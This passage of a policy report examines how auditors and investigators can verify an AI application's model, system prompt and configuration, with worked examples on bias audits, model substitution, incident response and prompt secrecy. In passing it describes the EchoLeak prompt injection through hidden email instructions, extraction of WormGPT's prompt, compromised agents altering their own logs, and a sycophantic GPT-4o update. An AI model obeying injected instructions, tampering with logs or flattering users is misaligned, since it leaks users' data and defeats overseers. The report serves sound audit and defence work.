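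At the second level, the auditor also knows the model's name, and can rent Larkspur 2 and test it directly on the same claims, with the policy clause pasted in. If the gap appears there too, the model is the most likely cause. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be something the insurer added. Neither result is conclusive, because the model may behave differently under the insurer's instructions.

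The third level adds the prompt and configuration, which can contain instructions that work against users' interests. Lin and colleagues found at least one such instruction in 34 of the 88 products they examined, counting only those that three experts agreed on. The auditor might find an instruction in the insurer's prompt to be cautious if a customer's residency is unclear. That instruction is a plausible cause of the gap, but reading it doesn't show that it has any effect.

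An auditor at this level can often go further by building a copy of the chatbot from the disclosed parts. The copy will be imperfect if the developer adds its own instructions, and the auditor can't build one at all if the application runs on a privately fine-tuned model, as Cursor does. At the fourth level, the insurer solves both problems by providing a test version of the real chatbot, which the auditor can change and re-run.

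Auditors more often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but those terms usually refer to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), white-box access means seeing the model's weights, architecture and internal activity. An auditor could have all of that for Larkspur 2 without seeing the insurer's prompt. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for something closer to the third level here: logs, the prompts in force, retrieved documents and configuration, without the weights. A law that gave auditors "grey-box access" would therefore need to define the term.

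### Running the cases with and without the prompt

At the fourth level, the auditor runs the same claims through several versions of the chatbot. The results might look like this.

| Version | Refusals, English names | Refusals, Polish names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As customers use it | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Without the system prompt | 21% | 22% | 1 point |
| With the prompt, minus the residency line | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
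| With the prompt, minus the internal guidance page | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

On these numbers, the prompt causes the gap, and the residency line accounts for nearly all of it. If the gap had stayed at 10 points without the prompt, the auditor would have checked the filters and the model next.

Removing the whole prompt is a crude test because it also removes the chatbot's restriction to home claims and its instructions on tone, so the answers may change for reasons unrelated to names. Deleting one line at a time makes the cause of a change easier to identify. The auditor also needs more cases than for the original complaint, because comparing two gaps takes about twice as many cases as measuring one gap with the same precision.

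"The prompt is the cause" also means only that changing the prompt would close the gap in this application. The same line might do no harm with another model, just as the same instruction about commissions affected some flight-booking models far more than others. Neumann and colleagues, who moved information about a user in and out of the system prompt to measure its effect, argue that audits should examine the prompt separately, alongside training data and outputs.

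The way an auditor presents the cases can matter as much as the applicants' names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that survived statistical correction. But when models were asked to rank four identical applications under different names, they tied them every time, and when asked to say in their own words what such a request was for, 89% of their answers called it a fairness or bias test. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more.

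The claims auditor should therefore send each copy in a separate conversation and mix the test claims with ordinary ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain instructions, so their results are weak evidence of what the same models would do under an insurer's two-page prompt.

### What studies of audit access have found

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, compared with asking it more questions or using more computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of access, questions and computing power.

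In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Extra questions and computing power helped much more than access to the model's internals. That makes sense because the estimate compares the model's average output for each group, and the auditor can see those outputs without access to the internals.

In the second task, the auditor had to detect a company that answered a question with the model's response to a different question. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many questions they asked. Auditors did better as they saw more of the model's internals.

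The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating lies from honest replies. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals averaged 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer averaged 0.92. But auditors trained on one type of lie did badly on others. Even with the most data and full access, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

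The study supports the general point that an auditor needs more access to explain or verify behaviour than to measure it, though the first two of its three tasks used very simple models with five inputs. It doesn't show how much a disclosed system prompt would help an auditor, because none of the tasks varied access to one.

Auditors often get less access than they ask for. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

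### Checking which model answers

Suppose the insurer says its chatbot runs on Larkspur 2, and the auditor wants to check. If the model is hosted, the auditor has no file to inspect, so they have to compare the chatbot's answers with those of a trusted copy.

The simplest comparison uses one multiple-choice question. Suppose the real model answers "A" 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute answers "A" 60% of the time. The auditor asks each service the question *n* times and compares the two shares. The usual standards are a 5% risk of flagging an honest provider and an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one (the test's "power"), which correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The 0.65 is the average of the two rates:

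*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

So the auditor needs about 356 answers from each service. Collecting them is cheap, but a provider can make the audit expensive by using the substitute for only one request in ten. The share of "A" answers then falls only to 69%, and the auditor needs about 33,000 answers from each service.

Researchers have built tests that get more information out of each answer. Model Equality Testing compares two whole sets of texts. LLMmap sends carefully chosen questions and matches the replies to a library of known models, a method called fingerprinting. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), designed for applications that use tools, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies,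 scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the provider's sampling settings, and counts the replies that still look unusual.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked the first two methods on services they had set up, so they knew the right answers. The results for the methods in the last two rows of the table come from their designers' own experiments.

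| Test | Requests the substitute answered | Substitutions caught | Honest services wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | All | 95% | 3% |
| Model Equality Testing | All | 81% | 5% |
| AgentProv | All | All 630 pairs of models | 0 of 36 |
| API-TAIL | One in ten | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, 0% in the worst | At most 7% |

API-TAIL did worst at detecting an older release of the same model, hosted by its own developer. Even when that release answered a quarter of the requests, the test caught it only 7% of the time. Compressed copies of a model are also hard to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell the original model's text from a compressed copy's, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities that a service assigns to each word gives much stronger evidence, but many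 services don't release them.

A low rate of false alarms can also lead to many false accusations if most providers are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services use a substitute, and an auditor tests them all with LLMmap at the rates in the table. The auditor would catch about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask a provider for its records, but too weak to justify publishing its name.

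Hidden prompts make false alarms much more common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 hosted services and found that 44% processed messages differently from the model's official template, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden prompt. They then changed only the system message on five models, in three ways each. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three where the only change was a single space. AgentProv did so in one.

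The claims chatbot has a two-page prompt and retrieved documents, so most of these tests would flag it even if the insurer were telling the truth about Larkspur 2. An auditor who has the prompt can give the trusted copy the same text and compare the two fairly. Disclosing the prompt therefore makes it much easier to check what the insurer says about the model.

The auditor also needs a reliable copy of the model for comparison. The auditor can run an open-weight model independently, and for a hosted model can use the developer's official service as the reference. But if the developer changes Larkspur 2 without announcing it, the chatbot and the reference will change together, and the auditor could detect the change only by comparing new answers with ones saved earlier.

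The largest known problems are among resellers that offer well-known models without the developers' permission. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 services from three such resellers, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. Some services sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The researchers had identified 17 of these resellers, and individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, so this failure rate is weak evidence about an insurer with an ordinary contract.

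A service can run the model it claims to run and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money. Accurately disclosing the model's name would not have revealed the problem, but disclosing its configuration might have.

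### Checking a published prompt

An auditor can check a disclosed prompt similarly by running it on the disclosed model and comparing the answers with the live chatbot's. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to detect political or religious changes to a system prompt. Its software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each set of answers, and measures the distance between the two averages. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance would produce a distance that large.

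On three models with short, invented prompts, the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases, including those where the prompt told the model not to reveal its beliefs. In another test, based on Grok 4's real prompt, it classified all 50 pairs correctly. Such a monitor might have raised an alarm in July 2025, when xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on text that was missing from its published prompts, but it would not have shown what the missing text was.

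The method assumes that the model stays the same, so an update to the model could be mistaken for a change of prompt. Matching answers don't prove that the prompts are the same, because a hidden instruction that applies only to customers who mention a lawyer wouldn't change the answers to ordinary test questions.

### Hashes, secure hardware and sealed commitments

Statistical tests give probabilities. Cryptography can give firmer answers, but to narrower questions.

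If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, an auditor can compare the model file's hash with the one the developer published. A match proves that the file is genuine but not that the chatbot uses it, since the insurer could keep the file on one server and run a different model on another.

Attestation closes much of that gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the code and data loaded into this area, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). If the hash matches that of the software the company says it runs, the auditor knows that this software is running on genuine hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth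 and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside such hardware and posting the signed results in a public registry, so that users can check that they are using the model the auditor tested.

Attestation adds fairly little computing overhead. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 requests at once, the number of words it processed per second fell by less than 3%, although the wait for the first word rose by 16%. The obstacle is that the provider has to offer it. For the claims chatbot, the developer would have to attest the model and the insurer its own software.

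An attested program can still behave unfairly. It can also load its prompt from a database that the insurer can edit at any time, in which case the signed report covers the program but not the prompt. To cover the prompt, the insurer would have to include it in what the hardware measures. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A sealed commitment lets the insurer keep its prompt secret now and prove later what the prompt was. Each time the prompt changes, the insurer's software generates a long random value, joins it to the prompt, hashes the two together and publishes the hash in a dated public log. If an investigator later asks about a particular day, the insurer hands over the prompt and random value for that date. The investigator recomputes the hash and checks it against the log.

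Cryptographers want a commitment to be "hiding", so that it reveals nothing about the text, and "binding", so that nobody can open it to a different text later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an insurer that wants to keep its claims model private. The random value keeps the text hidden. Without it, a competitor who obtained a draft of the prompt could hash the draft and learn whether the insurer was using it.

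The commitment proves that the text existed when the hash went into the log and that nobody has changed it since. The insurer could cheat by logging ten prompts a day and later revealing the most flattering one, so a rule should require one entry for each version in use and let the investigator demand to see any of them. The commitment alone can't show that the chatbot ran on that prompt, but the investigator can replay saved conversations with the revealed text, or the insurer can add attestation.

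Companies can commit to a model as well as a prompt. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a provider could then prove that a particular answer came from the committed model without revealing the model. These "zero-knowledge proofs" are still very slow for large language models, according to Cai and colleagues. They also don't establish how well the model performs in general. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit and still fail on new data, so the auditor should use test cases that the provider hasn't seen.

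### Whether testing makes disclosure unnecessary

One could argue that auditors should test an application's behaviour rather than examine the company's internal documents, because customers deal with the behaviour and never see the prompt. Testing behaviour is enough to find unfair treatment. The auditor in the example found the gap for customers with Polish names without knowing anything about how the chatbot was built, and would have found it wherever the insurer had put the instruction.

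Testing is much weaker at finding rare behaviour. Suppose the prompt tells the chatbot to end the conversation if a customer mentions a solicitor, and one customer in a thousand does. An auditor sampling ordinary conversations at random would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once, and might mistake it for a technical fault. Someone reading the prompt would notice the instruction immediately and could confirm its effect with a few messages.

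Testing also gives a company little to act on. Camargo's proof means the insurer and the developer could each blame the other for the gap in refusals, and the auditor could not refute either from the answers alone. Cai and colleagues add that a dishonest provider can learn to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Disclosure doesn't prevent that, but with a dated record of every prompt and model version, the auditor would at least know when to test again.

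### Whether disclosure can replace testing

A company that publishes its model and prompt still needs audits, because many biases don't come from any instruction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that varies one feature of a request at a time and checks whether the model's decision changes. In these tests, the models' decisions shifted with the fluency and formality of the writing, although their stated reasoning did not mention these factors. A claims chatbot with the same bias would treat customers who write poor English worse, and neither its prompt nor its explanations would reveal the bias.

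Good instructions aren't reliable evidence of how a product will behave either. Lin and colleagues found that more than 90% of products had at least one instruction protecting users' control over what the AI does. But 18% had instructions that undermined that control, which was the most common kind of harmful instruction. Many of these told coding assistants and other agents to carry out planned actions without asking the user. If a prompt contains both kinds of instruction and they conflict, a reader can't tell which one the model will follow.

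A prompt with no contradictions also needs testing. The insurer's prompt forbids the chatbot from estimating payouts, but to find out whether the chatbot obeys, someone has to pose as a worried customer with a ruined kitchen floor and keep asking for an estimate.

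## Tracing failures and misuse to their source

An auditor tests an application as it is today, but someone investigating an incident may need to know which model the application was using several weeks ago and what instructions it had. Supporters of disclosure expect it to help investigators find faults, limit the harm, and trace misuse to its source. It may help much less with misuse, because people who use AI for fraud want to stay hidden, while companies affected by a faulty model usually want the fault found.

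### What a responder needs

Suppose a vendor uses a hosted model to build a tool that summarises patients' records, and a hospital buys it. One summary gives the wrong dose of a drug. An investigator needs four things to find out why.

| What the investigator needs | What it can settle | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether a known fault or a recent update could be the cause | The developer; also the application provider, if it runs an open-weight model |
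| System prompt in force at the time | Whether an instruction caused the error or should have prevented it | The application provider; the developer has any instructions it added |
| Configuration at the time | Whether a tool, filter, retrieved document or routing rule played a part | Mostly the application provider |
| Logs | What the model received and what it produced | The provider and the developer, each for its own side, until they delete them |

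The hospital has the faulty summary and the patient's record, but it may have none of the items listed in the table. It has to ask the vendor for them, and the vendor has to ask the developer.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" to mean any record generated by using an AI system, including prompts, replies, tool outputs, timestamps and error codes. If the vendor logs the complete input for every request, the logs already contain the system prompt. A separate history of system prompts is still worth keeping, because logs full of patients' details are a privacy risk and companies have good reasons to delete them early. The fixed text of a system prompt rarely contains anything personal, so the vendor can keep every old version for years.

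*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that incident reports include the exact model and system version, any non-sensitive sampling settings, and the tools the application used. Companies would keep the full logs and the system's change history, and give them to investigators on request.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices that Copilot's filters had missed the attack, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They would have needed logs and the model's intermediate reasoning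 to find out, and knowing the name of the base model would not have helped.

Agents need longer records because they act over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes which tools the agent called and which it could have called, and how much human supervision it had and how much its designers intended. They also warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, so the logs have to be tamper-resistant. These are experts' judgements that nobody has tested on a set of real incidents, but the point about tools seems hard to dispute, since a bill of materials that lists an email tool can't show whether the agent used it.

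### Twelve of forty applications

Suppose the hospital uses 40 AI applications. On 20 April, the developer of Larkspur 2 warns customers that the model sometimes changes micrograms to milligrams, a thousandfold error, when it summarises a long record.

The hospital's inventory lists the base model of each of its 40 applications. A search finds that 12 of them use Larkspur 2. Without the inventory, staff would have to ask every vendor and wait for the slowest reply, or test all 40 applications. If each test takes four hours, the inventory cuts testing time from 160 hours to 48.

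Staff then run the same 300 invented records through each of the 12 applications. Seven give no wrong doses. Four of these have a filter that checks every dose against the original record and blocks mismatches, and the other three have a system prompt that tells the model to leave doses out. The hospital switches off the remaining five, which get doses wrong.

The inventory produced 12 suspects, and it took testing to find the five that were dangerous. Had the hospital relied on the inventory alone, it would have lost seven tools that were working. (For the first few hours that may well be the right decision. Staff can switch off all 12 and restore each one as it passes.)

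The seven applications that passed aren't equally safe. A filter that compares numbers does the same thing every time, while a model may occasionally fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. After 300 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about five wrong summaries a day from a tool that writes 500. The hospital should ask for a filter on the three applications that rely on a prompt instruction before it trusts them. To identify those three, it needs to see the prompts and configurations or get an honest answer from the vendors.

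All of this depends on an accurate inventory. If a vendor moved to Larkspur 2 in February and told nobody, the search would miss a thirteenth application, and nobody would test it. The model contract clause that Friedman and Leiserson drafted is meant to prevent this by requiring a contractor to keep an inventory of software, models, datasets, tools and services good enough for a "timely assessment" of any newly discovered problem.

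### What was running in March

Switching off five applications doesn't help patients who have already received a wrong dose. The developer says an update on 3 March introduced the fault. Staff therefore have to recheck summaries from every application that has used the faulty model without protection since then, which is a different set from the five they switched off. Three of the hospital's applications might look like this.

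| Application | On 20 April | What the dated history adds | Summaries to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | Uses Larkspur 2 and fails the test | No changes since January | 3 March to 20 April |
| Ward handover notes | Uses Larkspur 2 and passes the test | The vendor added the dose filter on 1 April | 3 March to 31 March |
| Clinic letters | Uses another model | The vendor dropped Larkspur 2 at the end of 10 April | 3 March to 10 April |

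With just a current list and the test results, staff would recheck only the discharge letters. The list would mislead them about who was harmed, because it makes the other two applications look safe.

A useful history needs only an entry for each change to the model, prompt or configuration, with the time the change took effect. But an application provider can't date a change it doesn't know about. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and made it, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined badly. If an application's hosted model changed like that, its provider could search a complete record of its own prompts without finding the cause.

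Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If Larkspur's developer did the same, its logs on 20 April would go back only to 21 March and miss the first 18 days of the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt for no retention, which a hospital might well want to protect its patients' privacy. Only the vendor or the hospital could then have records.

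### What the rules ask companies to record

ETSI's standard EN 304 223, from December 2025, comes close to requiring a dated history. It requires developers to create an audit trail covering the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts, partly for incident response. It only recommends a log of changes to prompts and configuration, and sharing that log is optional.

The hospital's vendor counts as a developer under ETSI's broad definition, and the hospital is a system operator that must keep an inventory of its assets and log system and user actions. The standard therefore requires the records needed for the search that found the 12 applications. Its requirements for prompt history are weaker. A vendor could arguably comply by documenting how it manages prompts without keeping the wording of old ones, and a vendor that kept every version could still refuse to show them to the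 hospital.

The EU's AI Act will require companies to log what high-risk systems do and keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may pass before anyone notices an attack planted gradually. Those duties have been delayed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

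Two American states have set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's statute is already in force, and Counsel Stack, a legal database, gives its wording. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
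| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

These laws would not have helped the hospital. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, and cover only "critical safety incidents". In the New York State Senate's published text, these are specified kinds of catastrophic harm, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. A thousandfold dosing error would not qualify, even if a patient died.

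New York's incident reporting form will have to cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the form to cover the model version, the prompt or the configuration, and a developer may not know the last two. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's first version in December 2025, she said in her memo that a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated company had modified could describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

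Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident on purpose to make the victim disclose confidential information in its report. That risk is a reason to keep detailed records but file short reports. But a developer can answer follow-up questions within days only if it was keeping records before the incident, and neither reporting deadline requires it to. It is also too early to judge the reports themselves, because California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

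### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free Python package that many AI applications use to send requests to different companies' models. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages, traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through a compromise of Trivy. Trivy is a security scanner and one of the SBOM tools that Prado and colleagues tested.

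The attackers used the token to publish two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. People downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which runs the site, says it was two hours and 32 minutes.

No bill of materials would have revealed the attack. People noticed it because a bug in the malware started so many processes that it crashed the machine, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. A scanner could not have matched the bad versions against a list until someone published a warning. The formal advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, is timestamped 16:15 UTC. LiteLLM says the first malicious version appeared at 10:39, and by either account PyPI had withdrawn both versions before the advisory.

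The remaining task was to find out who had installed them, and a list of components could have helped. As with Log4j, some companies had LiteLLM only because another component depended on it. With a full list, they would have known within minutes that they used it. The version number mattered too, because anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 or earlier that day was safe, as was anyone using LiteLLM's official packaged server.

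But the list had to be from the right day. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest at the time. A vendor might rebuild its software every few hours but produce an SBOM only once a month. Its March list could accurately show version 1.82.6 and its April list 1.83.0, even though a build on the afternoon of 24 March had run the malware and leaked the vendor's keys. LiteLLM advised users to check their build and deployment logs, and volunteers wrote scripts to search those logs for the two compromised versions. Users could have checked faster if an SBOM had been saved automatically with every build.

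The AI-specific fields would have added nothing, because LiteLLM is ordinary software and belongs on an ordinary SBOM. An AIBOM that included a full, dated SBOM would probably have saved some companies hours of searching. No list would have spared them the most laborious part of the response, which probably included days of replacing keys. Datadog Security Labs told companies to assume that every credential on an affected machine was stolen, and to look for signs that the attackers were still inside, "not just package presence".

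### Tracing misuse to a model, a provider or a user

Suppose a gang sends thousands of letters in the home insurer's name, asking customers to confirm their bank details, and an AI clearly wrote them. The question of where the letters came from has several answers, and each needs different evidence.

If investigators trace the letters to a model, its developer learns which safeguard failed. The fingerprinting tests described earlier can help if investigators can query the service that wrote the letters, but a letter by itself is poor evidence of which model was used. To identify the application provider that ran the service, investigators usually rely on payments, web hosting or an account with a model developer. Often only the provider's logs can show which user asked for the letters.

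Investigators can trace a service to its base model without learning who its customers are. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Grok version appeared to be little more than a system prompt on top of xAI's model. The researchers found this out by getting the chatbots to reveal their instructions.

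Account records can also lead to the wrong person. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its hosted AI services and selling that access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The account records would have led first to the customers whose credentials had been stolen. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four people it held responsible. Identifying them took a lawsuit and an investigation, and a register of AI applications would have helped very little.

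### If offenders won't disclose

Someone who sells a fraud tool will not file an AIBOM, or will file a false one. On this view, a disclosure rule burdens honest companies without catching the people it targets.

That is correct for services like WormGPT, but it is less of a problem when criminals misuse lawful products. If the gang wrote its letters with an ordinary writing assistant, the assistant's provider has no reason to protect the gang. It can search any logs it still has for the wording and find the account. The record of who used the application matters far more here than a published prompt.

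Supporters of disclosure can also propose duties for companies that offenders depend on. A criminal service built on a hosted model needs a company to run that model, and the law could require the host to keep records linking each request to an account for a set time, which it can do without the offender's cooperation. But a default of 30 days would be too short for many fraud inquiries, which begin when victims notice that money is missing, and longer retention means storing more of everyone else's conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies keep logs for an initial period and extend it if someone needs to investigate, or if the application handles something risky such as a user's money. These measures don't require publishing anything, and they have no effect on a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no outside company hosts it.

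The records would be more useful if hosts verified who was opening each account. These checks could be stricter for customers who want unusual privileges. Ezell and colleagues argue that limiting who qualifies for zero data retention could itself reduce misuse. The checks fail if the offender uses a stolen account, as in the Microsoft case, or buys access from one of the anonymous resellers that Zhang and colleagues found. Hosts would have to treat resale without checks as a breach of contract and look for it. Customers' identity documents should stay private too, since fraudsters could use them if they were public.

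For AI agents, Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) giving each running instance of a system an identifier, so that people dealing with it could look up relevant information and investigators would know whom to contact. Suppose a travel company's AI agent makes 400 fake bookings at a small hotel. The hotel's website has logged the agent's identifier, so investigators can trace the bookings to the company and, through its records, to the customer who gave the order. Pustozerova and colleagues would keep similar records inside the system, showing who started each task, who delegated it to whom, and whether the agent was using a particular person's permissions or its own.

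The hotel has to be able to see an agent's identifier, and someone has to run a directory that connects the identifier to a company. The company can keep the record linking the identifier to a customer in its own files, and the police can request it. A malicious agent could carry no identifier, or someone else's. Websites could turn away agents without one, but an agent that passes for a human visitor would get through, so the scheme works best for agents whose providers want other businesses to trust them.

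Penalties for false statements address companies that lie in their disclosures. The text from the New York State Senate prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The rule doesn't apply to the insurer, the hospital's vendors or anyone selling WormGPT, though contracts can cover some of them. Friedman and Leiserson note that if a product differs from its bill of materials, that can be a breach of contract on its face, so the buyer has a case without having to prove the vendor's intent.

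A company can be penalized for a false disclosure even if it made the disclosure only in a confidential filing or a contract. Publishing the disclosure makes it more likely that someone will catch a lie. A Cursor user who found Kimi's name in the program's traffic could compare it with the company's public announcement, which he could not have done with a confidential filing.

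## What disclosure would cost

Fraudsters and competitors can read a published prompt, not just the people who can catch a lie in it. In the United States, a company could ask a court to rule that the government has no right to make it publish the prompt. Even a company willing to publish has to spend time on the disclosure.

### Whether a published prompt helps attackers

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the idea in 1883 for military ciphers, which an enemy would probably capture eventually. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key much faster than it can replace the whole system.

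OWASP, the security organisation behind the CycloneDX format, similarly advises companies in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. OWASP says the real danger comes from giving the model a job that ordinary access checks should do, not from the prompt's wording. An attacker can also work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds.

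Suppose the insurer's prompt instructs the chatbot to look up a policy only after the customer has given the correct date of birth. A thief who reads that line learns that the policy records have no other safeguard, and can try to persuade the chatbot to skip the check. The insurer should have built the check into the lookup tool, so that the tool would reject any request from someone who hadn't logged in and publishing the line would do no harm. Without a check in the tool, secrecy gives poor protection, because a thief could find the same gap by posing as a forgetful customer.

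This argument is about how companies ought to build applications, and some don't build them that way. Three of the hospital's tools in the dosing example relied on a prompt instruction alone. For an application like that, publishing the prompt saves attackers some work. To use invented numbers, suppose a fraudster who wants a written promise of payment from the claims chatbot needs 200 attempts without the prompt and 40 with it. At two minutes an attempt, publishing the prompt cuts the work from nearly seven hours to 80 minutes. If the insurer's final filter blocks every promise of money, the fraudster fails either way. A company could measure the difference for its own application by giving two teams of testers the same task and showing the prompt to only one of them.

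Secrecy is also hard to keep. Even WormGPT's sellers couldn't protect their prompt, and GitHub has large unofficial collections of prompts from other products. These collections don't show how often extraction works, because people post only their successes. But a company with a popular product should probably assume that attackers already have its prompt. Attackers would learn more from the published prompt of an obscure claims chatbot that nobody has bothered to probe.

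A model's name mostly saves attackers some guessing, though it would also let them rent Larkspur 2 and practise out of the insurer's sight.

Some material should stay private whatever the rule. The insurer's prompt might contain lines like these.

| Line in the prompt | What a hostile reader could do with it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tone, restriction to home claims | Very little | Publish |
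| Suggest the online form before a phone call | Very little, though customers may complain | Publish |
| Never promise a payout | Look for a way round it | Publish, and have a filter enforce it |
| Send water claims above £2,000 to the fraud team | Claim £1,950 | Publish the line with the figure blacked out |
| Password for the policy database | Log in | Remove it from the prompt and change the password |

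Like Kerckhoffs's key, the fraud threshold is a small piece of information that works only while cheats don't know it, and the insurer can change it if it leaks. Keeping it private is therefore consistent with the principle. But the insurer might also use "fraud prevention" as a reason to hide the line about phone calls, which is why the AI Futures Project wants outside experts to check whatever a company blacks out.

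### When a prompt is a trade secret

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the California and federal definitions, which are similar.

Anthropic's published prompts can't qualify as trade secrets. xAI's claim would have been weak even before it published any prompts, because its co-founder had said the company deliberately left them unprotected. The insurer's prompt might qualify in part, since half a page of carefully tested rules for interpreting water damage clauses could be a secret, though a polite tone is not. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific working details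 than for general descriptions, because competitors can copy the details.

It is less clear whether the insurer has kept those rules secret, since it gives them to a model that talks to the public. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether information can still be a trade secret if the model freely provides it.

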